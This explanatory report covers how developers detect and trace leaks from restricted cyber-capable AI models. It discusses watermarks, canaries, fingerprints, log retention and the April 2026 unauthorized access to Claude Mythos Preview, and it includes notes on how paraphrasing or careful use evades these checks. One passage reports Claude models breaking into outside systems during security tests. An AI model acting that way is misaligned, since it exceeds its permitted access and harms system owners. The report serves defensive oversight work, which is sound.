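# Detecting and attributing leaked outputs of restricted-access AI models

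## What can leak from a restricted model and how a leak is noticed

A restricted-access model is an AI model that its developer offers only to approved users, because its abilities could do serious harm if misused. Developers call the approved organisations partners. In 2026 the harm is mostly hacking. The strongest models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, which helps attackers as much as the people who repair the software. A developer that gives such a model to a few hundred partners therefore wants to detect leaks, which occur when a partner, or someone using a partner's access, passes something on to an unapproved person.

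### Who has access now

As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page lists six models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the label for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and raise the risk of misuse. Three of the six are restricted to approved partners: Claude Mythos 5 (listed on June 9), Mythos 5.1 (August 31) and Mythos 5.2 (November 9). The other three, all Claude Fable models listed on the same dates, are on general sale.

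The partner scheme began with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's April 7 announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic added another 150 in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), so the total is about 200.

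The number is probably higher today. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of a broader scheme, described on its *Cyber Verification Program* page. That tier, Specialized Access, allows up to 25 approved users per organisation. Red Team Access, for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, allows up to 75. Defense Access has no default limit, and individuals such as independent researchers can apply for it with a passport or driving licence. All three tiers include Mythos models, so a "partner" can now be an individual bug hunter as well as an organisation such as a bank.

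OpenAI runs a comparable programme called Daybreak. Only businesses can apply for its Red tier, which gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval from OpenAI. Much of the benefit to these customers is that the models refuse fewer requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% of an internal set of advanced hacking requests, compared with 1.5% for the general model it is based on. The programme's rules forbid resale, proxying (relaying other people's requests) and any downstream access for outsiders.

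### Access, outputs and capability

Access leaks when someone without approval gets to use the model itself. An employee shares a login, a thief copies an API key (the string of characters that lets a program call the model), or a contractor's account gives more access than it should, as when outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A security executive interviewed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought that thousands of people probably had access across the first 40 or so companies. An outsider who gets in can ask the model anything until someone shuts the account. The provider has one advantage, since every request still reaches its own servers. Short-lived keys also limit the damage. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting long-lived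 keys in that tier.

An output leaks when text the model has already produced, such as a vulnerability report, attack code or a transcript, reaches someone who isn't authorized to have it. This can happen without any contact with the provider's servers, as when a partner's employee pastes a report into an email. But much of this text is meant to be shared. A vulnerability report is useful only once it reaches the software's maintainer, and Anthropic treats coordinated disclosure (telling the maintainer privately, then publishing) as ordinary use. Security firms with the right approval may also give their customers finished work, though never the model's raw output. Finding Mythos-written text on a public website therefore doesn't prove a leak unless someone also establishes that the text wasn't allowed to be there.

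A model's capabilities leak through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's owner may need a great many answers from the teacher, but each can look harmless, and the finished student may never repeat a sentence from them. The provider has to notice the bulk questioning while it is happening or recognise afterwards that the student resembles the teacher.

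### From suspicion to proof

Detection means learning that a leak has happened, and attribution means learning which partner, account or person it came from. A provider can easily detect a leak without being able to attribute it. If a distinctive passage of Mythos output turns up on a criminal forum, for example, the provider knows something went wrong, but any of 200 organisations could be responsible.

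Tracing a leak to an account requires evidence that differs between accounts. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents to their operators, states that only the vendor's records can tie a session to an account, because accounts exist only at the vendor, and that an ordinary watermark at best proves which model wrote the text.

Identifying an account doesn't necessarily identify a person, because the account may be used by a team, an automated pipeline running on a single key, or a thief. The provider can identify only the account, so finding out who used it requires the partner's staff records and device logs. This is a good reason to require company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant sign-in, as Anthropic's two upper tiers do, because they tie accounts to people before anything goes wrong.

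How much proof a provider needs depends on whom it must convince. Cutting a partner off takes very little, since Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. Courts require more. In common-law countries, a civil claim for damages must be shown to be more likely true than not, and a criminal charge must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. In both, the accused partner's own expert can attack the evidence. If that evidence is a secret-key watermark, the expert can point out that the provider holds the key, runs the test, and could have produced the marked text itself. An outsider might also have spoofed the watermark, which means making text that carries someone else's mark so that the wrong party takes the blame. The scheme in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026)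 is designed to address this weakness. If a text passes its check, the text is guaranteed to be close to something the marked model really produced.

### How a model generates text

Most of the evidence discussed below depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing its words, so the mechanism matters.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is" as an example. Software first turns the prompt into five numbers, one per token: 785, 6722, 315, 9856, 374. The model uses these to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.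 A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn.

Entropy measures how open each draw is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

If "Berlin" has a probability of 99% and one other word has the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits and the next word is almost forced. Four equally likely words give 2 bits. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives examples of high and low entropy. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" fits, but after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right.

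Text made up mostly of forced choices is called low-entropy text. Much computer code is low-entropy because a wrong symbol breaks the program, though programmers have some freedom in comments and names. This is a problem for restricted models because the dozen lines of code that exploit a software flaw, which are what a criminal wants, may contain hardly any free choices. A three-page English account of the same flaw contains hundreds.

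### What has to be in place beforehand

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to text during generation and can detect only with a secret key. Anthropic adapted its method from SynthID-Text, in which the key replaces the ordinary source of randomness used to choose each word. The provider must apply the mark while the model writes the text and cannot add it to a copy that has already leaked. Anthropic announced its marking on August 14, 2026, two months after Mythos 5 came out, and started with new models, so text that Mythos 5 wrote in its first weeks carries no mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists all three numbered Mythos models as marked. Anthropic states that the mark carries no information about the user or organisation, and it frames the detection result as the likelihood that Claude was involved. That is weak evidence of a leak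 when millions of people use unrestricted Claude models. To identify which partner leaked a text, the provider would need a recipient mark, meaning a watermark or other variation that differs for each recipient. Recipient marks are vulnerable to collusion, in which partners compare copies to find or blur the differences.

Canary content is invented or distinctive material, such as a made-up function name or a reference to a nonexistent report, that someone plants so that its appearance elsewhere reveals copying. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) used, in one version, a randomly chosen citation that a machine-written review would contain and an honest reviewer would have no reason to include. Whoever plants a canary must do so before the leak and keep a private record of who received which one. Canaries have limited use in security work because a false detail in a vulnerability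 report can waste hours of a defender's time or end up in a patch.

Output fingerprints are traits that a model's answers have without anyone adding them, such as habits of phrasing or characteristic mistakes. They are the only kind of evidence that doesn't require preparing the text beforehand. To have something to compare against, the provider must keep the model running or keep a good stock of its answers after retiring it. All partners who use the same model get the same traits, so a fingerprint can point to Mythos but not, by itself, to a particular bank.

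Usage logs are the provider's records of who sent which request, when, and what the model answered. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) uses a complete ledger of this kind as the gold standard for judging watermarks, but acknowledges that it is unrealistic in practice. If a leaked paragraph matches only one logged answer word for word, the provider can identify the account that received it. This works only if the provider stored the data and finds the leak before deleting them. Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. For Anthropic's strongest models, the availability of logs depends largely on its rules for how long it keeps their data. Low-entropy outputs are also hard to attribute from logs. If five partners asked for a fix to the same bug, all five records may contain the same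 four lines.

### The arithmetic of false accusation

The false accusation rate is the chance that a test implicates a recipient who did not leak. It is easy to underestimate because it grows with the number of suspects, even when the chance of falsely accusing any one of them is small.

Suppose a provider has 200 partners, a separate key for each, and a test that wrongly flags an innocent partner once in 1,000 times. The provider finds one leaked text and tests it against every key. If the tests are independent, the chance of flagging no innocent partners is 0.999^200, or about 0.82, so the chance of flagging at least one innocent partner is about 18%.

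Suppose the provider searches for leaks instead of waiting for one. It checks a million public texts against each of the 200 keys, using a much better test that gives a false match once in a million checks. Those 200 million checks would produce about 200 false matches. If five of the texts are real leaks and the test catches all five, the provider has about 205 matches, of which 2.4% are real. A partner accused on the basis of one such match would almost certainly be innocent, even though the one-in-a-million error rate is correct.

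The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerable chance of any false flag over the whole search (the family-wise error rate) by the number of checks. To keep that chance within 1% over 200 keys, each test can have a false-flag rate of at most 1 in 20,000. The correction holds even when the tests are not independent, which matters here because all 200 run on the same text.

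| Search | Number of checks | Error rate per check | Expected false matches | Evidence needed per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text, 200 keys | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 10 bits |
| One text, 200 keys, corrected | 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.01 | 14 bits |
| A million texts, 200 keys | 200 million | 1 in a million | 200 | 20 bits |
| A million texts, 200 keys, corrected | 200 million | 1 in 20 billion | 0.01 | 34 bits |

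The last column gives the error rate as a power of two, so a one-in-1,000 coincidence is about as rare as ten coin tosses all landing heads. The correction takes less extra evidence than the odds suggest, since going from one chance in 1,000 to one in 20 billion takes only about three and a half times as much. Han and Hashimoto (2026) make the underlying point in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* that the signal in a common type of watermark grows exponentially with the length of the text. An ideal mark that used all the entropy in the text would reach the roughly 34 bits this requires in about 17 tokens if each token carried 2 bits of entropy, but would need more than 400 tokens at 0.08 bits each. Real marks capture only part of the entropy and need longer texts. The correction therefore hardly matters for a long prose report, but it may make attribution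 impossible for a short piece of code.

Strict thresholds can work in practice. The test in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* still caught more than 90% of the reviews with a planted citation after a correction for many comparisons, and it flagged none of the unmarked reviews.

All of this assumes that the provider knows the true error rate. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) checked that assumption by running 100,000 unmarked Wikipedia passages against ten keys, a million tests in all, where earlier work had used only about 500 texts. The usual statistical test raised false alarms far more often than its formula predicted. One cause was repetition. These watermarks derive their randomness from the preceding few tokens, so the test counts a repeated phrase as new evidence each time it recurs. An encyclopedia entry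 on a genus of insects, full of repeated list formatting, got a false-match probability of 10⁻²¹, low enough to be flagged as watermarked at every threshold in the table. Replacing the approximate formula with an exact one and scoring each repeated sequence only once made theory and measurement agree almost perfectly. Code and machine logs are highly repetitive, so tests of leaked security material need both corrections.

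A million trials cannot confirm an error rate of one in 20 billion. *TextSeal* (2026), a recent watermark, was also checked on a million unmarked passages, which can only test error rates down to about one in a million. For lower rates, the provider relies on mathematics that assumes an innocent text is unrelated to the key. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* gives a reason to doubt this assumption. As marked text spreads, people absorb it, and their own writing may start to correlate with the keys.

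Stricter thresholds also let more real leaks through. Fernandez and colleagues set their threshold at one false alarm in 100,000 and tested text from a small 2023 model. With one fairly strong setting, they detected 77% of marked answers, but 30% after they randomly replaced about three in ten tokens. Rewriting the text with another language model makes the mark even harder to detect, and takes a leaker a minute.

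A provider can design a watermark that needs fewer comparisons. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) shows that using individual users' keys to decide whether a text has any mark leads to more false detections as users join, because the system takes the best score among all the keys, and the best of many random scores rises with the number of keys. The paper's alternative gives some tokens a general mark shared by all users and the other tokens the user's own mark. The million public texts then need one check each. At an error rate of one in a million, about one unmarked text is flagged by mistake, and only flagged texts are checked against the 200 individual keys. However, each mark covers fewer tokens, which makes detection less reliable, again most of all for short texts.

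Usage logs can also shorten the list of suspects. If only three accounts asked about the affected software in the month before the leak, the provider can test just those accounts' keys, and even the crude one-in-1,000 test then flags an innocent partner only 0.3% of the time. The provider has to choose the three accounts before it sees any scores, and it has to accept "none of them" as a possible answer, because one account will always match best even if all three are innocent.

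## Claude Mythos Preview reached through a contractor, April 2026

The tests described above start from a leaked text, but in April 2026 Anthropic had to deal with a handful of outsiders who had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and were using it. The public learned about this from journalists.

### From announcement to exposure

A few members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, and used it regularly from then on, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg published the story on April 21, based on documents its reporters saw and one person who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. That person also showed the reporters screenshots and gave a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access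 to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and so already had working credentials. The group used them and guessed where Anthropic hosted the new model, helped by details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. In *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, Hart (2026) quotes security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who called this an "entirely imaginable" kind of failure that the industry has handled routinely for 20 years. Hart adds that the Mercor breach was public knowledge before Mythos came out, so Anthropic had time to prepare for such guesses.

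The group said it wanted to play with new models. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group built things like simple websites and avoided hacking tasks, partly because those might have alerted Anthropic.

The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use an Anthropic model it shouldn't have had. The evidence for when the access began and for the claim that the use was harmless is weaker, because it depends on the source's word and on documents that only Bloomberg has seen. The source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) found no confirmed evidence of this.

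Anthropic doesn't appear to have published what its investigation found, and neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg has named the vendor. On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said new members would have to meet its security requirements before getting access, but didn't mention the April incident. Anthropic declined to name the new members (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). Keeping the names secret protects members from thieves looking for a way in, but it also means that an outsider who comes across someone using Mythos often can't tell whether that person has permission.

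### Who could reach the model

The official list in April covered about 50 organisations, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people at those organisations had access. The figure of thousands is an estimate by David Lindner, an executive at Contrast Security whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. At least two US government bodies, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reportedly had access as well. Contractors who test models for Anthropic don't appear on a list of partners, but some of them need the model to do their work, and the forum group gained access through one of them.

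Partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own interface or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that uses a cloud platform signs its staff in there, so the cloud company or the bank may hold the record that connects a request to a particular employee.

Any system for tracing leaks will have to handle far more users than this. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced hacking abilities and tools.

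### Whether Anthropic noticed

Anthropic has not said publicly that its own monitoring caught the group. Its statement refers to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests that the press enquiry came first. Hart concluded that the company could have spotted the breach, since it can log and track use of the model, but wasn't watching closely enough. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), argued that going without first-rate anomaly detection (software that flags unusual behaviour) would be "wildly irresponsible" if Mythos were as dangerous as Anthropic's marketing implied.

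Anthropic probably hadn't noticed the intrusion. Companies sometimes notice an intruder and keep quiet while they work out how far the intrusion goes, but the group still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared, two weeks after it got in. That is a long time to knowingly let intruders use a model that Anthropic considers too dangerous to sell.

The leak came to light because someone in the group talked to a reporter. A spy or a criminal would have had every reason not to, so this case is little evidence of how many others there were. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence, and a forum member getting in with a contractor's login doesn't show much about what a state can do. Still, nothing in the record suggests that Anthropic would have caught an intruder who kept quiet.

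### What the four methods could have shown

A watermark would have been almost no help, because Anthropic only began marking outputs four months later and its mark doesn't identify the user. A mark unique to each recipient could have identified the vendor's account, but only after someone had found one of the websites and thought to test it.

Planted material might have worked better, with some adaptation. Because the group was guessing at the model's location, the equivalent of canary content here is a decoy, a model address that Anthropic gives to nobody. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Hackread that defenders should take this general approach, preparing their systems so that an intruder's movements give the intruder away. He sells such tools, but the reasoning holds up. Approved users get the correct address from Anthropic and have no reason to try a decoy,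 so treating requests to it as suspicious produces few false accusations. However, a decoy catches only people who guess wrong first, so it would have missed the group if its first guess was right.

Given enough of the group's transcripts, Anthropic could have compared their output fingerprints with those of Mythos Preview and the company's weaker models to confirm which one the group was using. The same comparison could have tested the claim about other unreleased models, but it would not have identified the vendor.

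That leaves the usage logs. The live demonstration would have been the best clue for searching them, because if Anthropic had known its time or the prompts used, it could have looked up the matching request. Bloomberg had good reason not to share those details, since the search would have exposed its source. Anthropic could still have listed the accounts at its evaluation contractors that first called Mythos Preview on April 7 and checked what each had asked since. Both searches require that the logs still exist, which for newer models depends on the retention rule Anthropic adopted later.

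A search of old logs can miss incidents if it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a separate set of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. It missed a fourth, which turned up in August, because it left out a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that an initial filter flagged. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's April statement that it saw no sign of activity beyond the vendor may have the same weakness, because Anthropic didn't say which logs it had searched.

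### Telling a borrowed login from its owner

The contractor's credential was genuine, so it passed the login check. After login, the provider can detect unauthorised use only from the account's behaviour. Most misuse monitoring looks for harmful requests, so it would not flag a request for a simple website.

Which prompts look unusual depends on the account. Glasswing partners received the model to find software flaws and test their own defences, so hacking prompts would have looked normal in a partner's account, while a series of hobby websites would have stood out. The group's caution would have made it easier to notice there. But the group was using a contractor's access, and someone who evaluates AI models for a living may ask for nearly anything.

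The first check, before any study of behaviour, is whether the account has permission to use this particular model. The extract from Bloomberg's story in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* says that the person had permission to use Anthropic models and evaluation software, but not whether that permission covered Mythos. If it didn't, checking every request against a list of approved accounts would have blocked the group's first attempt and left a record of it. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to rely on subtler signals.

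New devices are the most direct of these signals. If a login appears on an unfamiliar laptop, or in two distant cities at once, someone other than its owner is probably using it. But people replace their laptops and travel, so one such event is weak evidence. Anthropic may not have seen this signal in the April case. If the group worked through the vendor's own systems, every request would have come from the vendor's usual network address, and only the vendor could have seen whose computer was behind it.

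Working hours help reveal unauthorized use when a person types the requests. If an evaluator who has always worked from nine to six starts using the model at two in the morning, the change is worth checking. But Mythos often works alone for long stretches. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes Anthropic engineers who set it to find flaws overnight and woke up to working attacks. Because night-time activity is normal for this model, the provider has to separate new human instructions from the hours of automatic work that follow.

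The mix of tasks is a more useful signal, provided the company has a written purpose for each account to compare it against. A contractor hired to grade chemistry answers has no obvious reason to build a music fan page, but an evaluator's purpose may be as broad as "try things".

Usage volume is a better signal for a single person than for a whole organisation. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens once its free credits ran out, so a hundred simple websites of 10,000 tokens each would cost $125. Anthropic also set aside up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing, or nearly $2 million for each of the about 50 organisations if they shared it evenly. An extra $125 would go unnoticed in a total of that size, but a hundred extra websites would be obvious in the record of one evaluator who normally sends 30 requests a day.

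Each signal alone produces too many alarms. Suppose 3,000 people have access and 1% of them sign in from a new device each day. The provider gets 30 alerts a day, nearly all innocent. If it acts only when the person is also working at unusual hours, as 5% of people do on a given day, the alerts fall to 1.5 a day. Also requiring an unusual task, which 2% of people have on a given day, leaves about one innocent alert a month, few enough for an investigator to follow up each one with a phone call.

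The true figure would be higher, because the three signals aren't independent. An employee at a conference might, on the same day, sign in from a borrowed laptop, work late in another time zone and try something new to show a colleague. Stricter rules also miss more intruders, since a careful one could use the contractor's account only in office hours and send a few ordinary requests at a time.

All of these comparisons need a separate history for each person, which shared accounts don't provide. Hackread reports that the outsiders exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors that do security testing, a detail missing from most other accounts of the incident. If ten people use one key, its logs show no regular hours or usual device, and an eleventh user blends in. Summer Fowler, another specialist quoted by IANS, asked for short-lived credentials and for logs that record who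 got in, which model they used and why. The reason is the hardest to record, since it has to come from the vendor. A provider can also run such checks as requests arrive, without keeping the text for long. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a similar system that Anthropic has since introduced, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

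### The Sora testers who announced their own leak

In an earlier leak of access, on November 26, 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a public web page where anyone could make videos with it. They also published an open letter complaining that OpenAI was using some 300 artists as unpaid testers and for publicity. Visitors' requests went to OpenAI under the testers' valid access, much as customers' requests do when commercial resellers sell access to AI models.

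The artists wanted OpenAI and the press to notice, and both did within hours. The forum group chose its tasks to avoid attention and kept its access for at least two weeks. Sora was also an unreleased product that OpenAI planned to sell, so a few hours of public use embarrassed the company somewhat and used some of its computing time. A few hours with Mythos Preview could have given a stranger working attacks on software that millions of people use.

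OpenAI ended the leak after about three hours by suspending early access for all the artists, which worked whether or not it knew whose login the page was using. Anthropic could have done something similar in April by cutting off the whole vendor, but that would also have stopped the vendor's legitimate work. It would have closed this route without showing who had used it or whether they had saved any of the model's answers.

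## How long Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs of its strongest models

Most of the searches that might have traced the Mythos Preview intruders depend on logs, which a provider can search only until it deletes them. During 2026, Anthropic and its business customers argued over how long to keep the data and who should hold it.

### Tracing a passage through a complete log

When a page from a vulnerability report appears on a criminal forum, a provider with a complete log can standardize the formatting, search the log for sequences of words from the page, and identify the account linked to the match.

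Two partners are very unlikely to receive the same passage of prose by chance. If each token carries 2 bits of entropy, a 30-token passage has about one chance in a billion billion (2⁶⁰) of being generated again for a second partner, even if that partner asks exactly the same question. The log also shows whether the text went from an account to the forum or the other way. If the page was on the forum on Monday and appears in an account's prompts on Thursday, someone using that account was probably pasting in text that had already leaked.

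A match shows who received the text first, and that may not be who leaked it. Partners send vulnerability reports to the people who maintain the software, so the leak could have come from a maintainer's inbox.

Leaked outputs are harder to trace when they come from products built on the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the company's code-scanning tool, Claude Security, now runs on Mythos 5 for business customers, and that security firms would build the model into their own products. Users of these products get a finding or a suggested patch and never talk to the model. If a security firm serves 1,000 customers through one account, Anthropic's log identifies only the firm. The product may also reformat the model's answer, so that the leaked text no longer matches the logged text word for word.

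An exact search misses rewritten text, but a provider can search for similar text. Krishna and colleagues tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). They built a database of 15 million language model outputs, rewrote some of them with a paraphrasing model, and searched the database for the closest match to each rewritten text. The search caught 80% to 97% of the rewritten texts, depending on the setting, and wrongly matched 1% of human-written texts. The same paraphrasing model cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, which doesn't search stored outputs, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

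Those results are good for spotting machine-written text but weaker as evidence against a partner, because a 1% error rate is far too high for a bulk search of public texts. Human writing is also easier to rule out. In a leak investigation, the innocent text most likely to be mistaken for the leak is another partner's report on the same software flaw, which has nearly the same meaning. A similarity search can shorten the list of suspects, but the provider needs more specific evidence to choose among them.

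### The ledger as a standard

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* turns the complete log into a formal standard. The ledger, Π, is an append-only list of exchanges, each consisting of a prompt x and a response u. A rule R(x, u) gives the set of strings that count as coming from that exchange. In the simplest version, these are exact pieces of the response. A more tolerant version also includes edited copies.

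The attribution function at time t, written 𝓡ₜ, takes any string and returns 1 if the ledger at that time makes the string attributable to the provider, and 0 otherwise. The function is deterministic, so anyone using the same ledger and rule gets the same answer. A rule that accepted every fragment would attribute even common words like "the" to the provider, so the paper imposes axioms on the rule and defines a property, attribution soundness, meant to make a claim of exclusive ownership defensible.

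A watermark detector is meant to return the same answers without access to the ledger. It makes a false positive when it returns 1 and 𝓡ₜ returns 0, and a false negative in the opposite case. The paper calls a watermark faithful if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of finding a string for which the detector and 𝓡ₜ return different values, even after querying the watermarked model and the detector. One known construction meets this standard for a model whose output bits are each a fair coin toss. The output of real models is much more predictable, especially when they write code.

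The function covers the provider as a whole, but it can be extended to accounts by keeping a ledger for each one and checking the same string against every ledger. If one account returns 1, the text went to that account, and if several do, they are all suspects. If none does, either the model didn't write the text or someone has rewritten it more than the rule allows.

With real logs, finding no match can also mean that the provider has deleted the record. In the formal model, a string that is attributable once stays attributable, because the ledger only grows. But if the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, the answer for a text written on June 10 changes from 1 (match) to 0 (no match) around July 10.

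### The argument over retention in 2026

Before June, many businesses used Anthropic's models under zero data retention agreements. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began requiring that all their prompts and outputs be stored for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, someone might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards.

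By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when automated systems flag it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Anthropic says it keeps the data to catch misuse. The stored outputs would also let someone trace a leaked text, but Anthropic doesn't give that as a reason.

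Securosis, a security research firm, argued that Amazon had stopped being a neutral broker on Bedrock, its platform for using AI models, because customers there could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's retention page, however, the Bedrock data are kept inside Amazon's cloud, which conflicts with Securosis's account. For the next model, Fable 5.1, Amazon keeps the data and its own staff review them, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, HKU SPACE's copy of Amazon's launch post. An investigator tracing a leak from a Bedrock account using that model would need Amazon's help.

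In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but still called the rule essential.

On August 19, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. Prompts and answers stay on servers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated software looks for patterns across conversations. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. When the software finds something, the customer gets the full alert, but OpenAI sees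 only its category and severity.

Anthropic announced a similar design on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company had worked on it with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, many of which have strict rules about who may see certain documents. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards has three optional parts: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and review by software alone. Anthropic's systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen logins and serious misuse, such as attempts to build hacking tools, and send alerts straight to the customer.

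Anthropic made the announcement when it launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called pricing and the change in data rules the launch's big win for customers. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use the two Fable models with zero data retention.

The public beta opened in November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each alert, called a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copies once the data reach the customer's storage, and their staff can't read the conversations stored there.

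### What Mythos partners can use now

Mythos partners can't use zero data retention. As of November, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days for every model on its Covered Models list. A temporary exception to this minimum covers only Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in eligible customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic decides when it ends.

Press reports and Anthropic's terms don't match on which models customer-held storage covers. Bonifacic (2026), *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* both include Mythos in their headlines. But Anthropic's terms introduce customer-held storage in a passage about Fable, and Amazon's launch post mentions only Fable 5 and 5.1. The confusion may come from Anthropic's phrase "Mythos-class models", which also covers Fable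 because the two share an underlying model.

The best evidence that Mythos partners are included is a statement by FIS, a financial technology company, in Anthropic's September announcement. FIS tests Anthropic's models on its own systems through Project Glasswing, and it said the new safeguards would expand that work while keeping the retained data in its own account. But FIS was endorsing a product that hadn't yet launched, and it may have had Fable in mind. A partner should assume that the 30-day rule applies to its Mythos work and that Anthropic or a cloud company holds the data, unless its contract with Anthropic provides otherwise.

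OpenAI's API terms offer a wider set of retention options and allow the company to withdraw zero retention after granting it.

| Arrangement | Who holds prompts and outputs | For how long | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard rule for Mythos and Fable | Anthropic or the cloud company | At least 30 days | Approved reviewers at Anthropic or the cloud company |
| Anthropic, temporary zero retention (Fable only) | Nobody but the customer | Not stored by the provider | The customer |
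| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customer storage | The customer | The customer decides | The customer |
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer decides, within OpenAI's technical requirements | The customer |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Not specified | OpenAI |

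OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a particular customer when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must tell the customer in writing beforehand. If a partner organisation itself is leaking outputs, the notice gives it time to stop, though this matters little if the suspect is one employee who never sees the notice.

### Leaks that surface after day 30

Keeping logs for 30 days makes sense for catching an attack in progress, but leaked text can take much longer to appear. Software makers commonly get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. A vulnerability report leaked 45 days after the model wrote it can still help attackers, but by then Anthropic has deleted the matching log entry.

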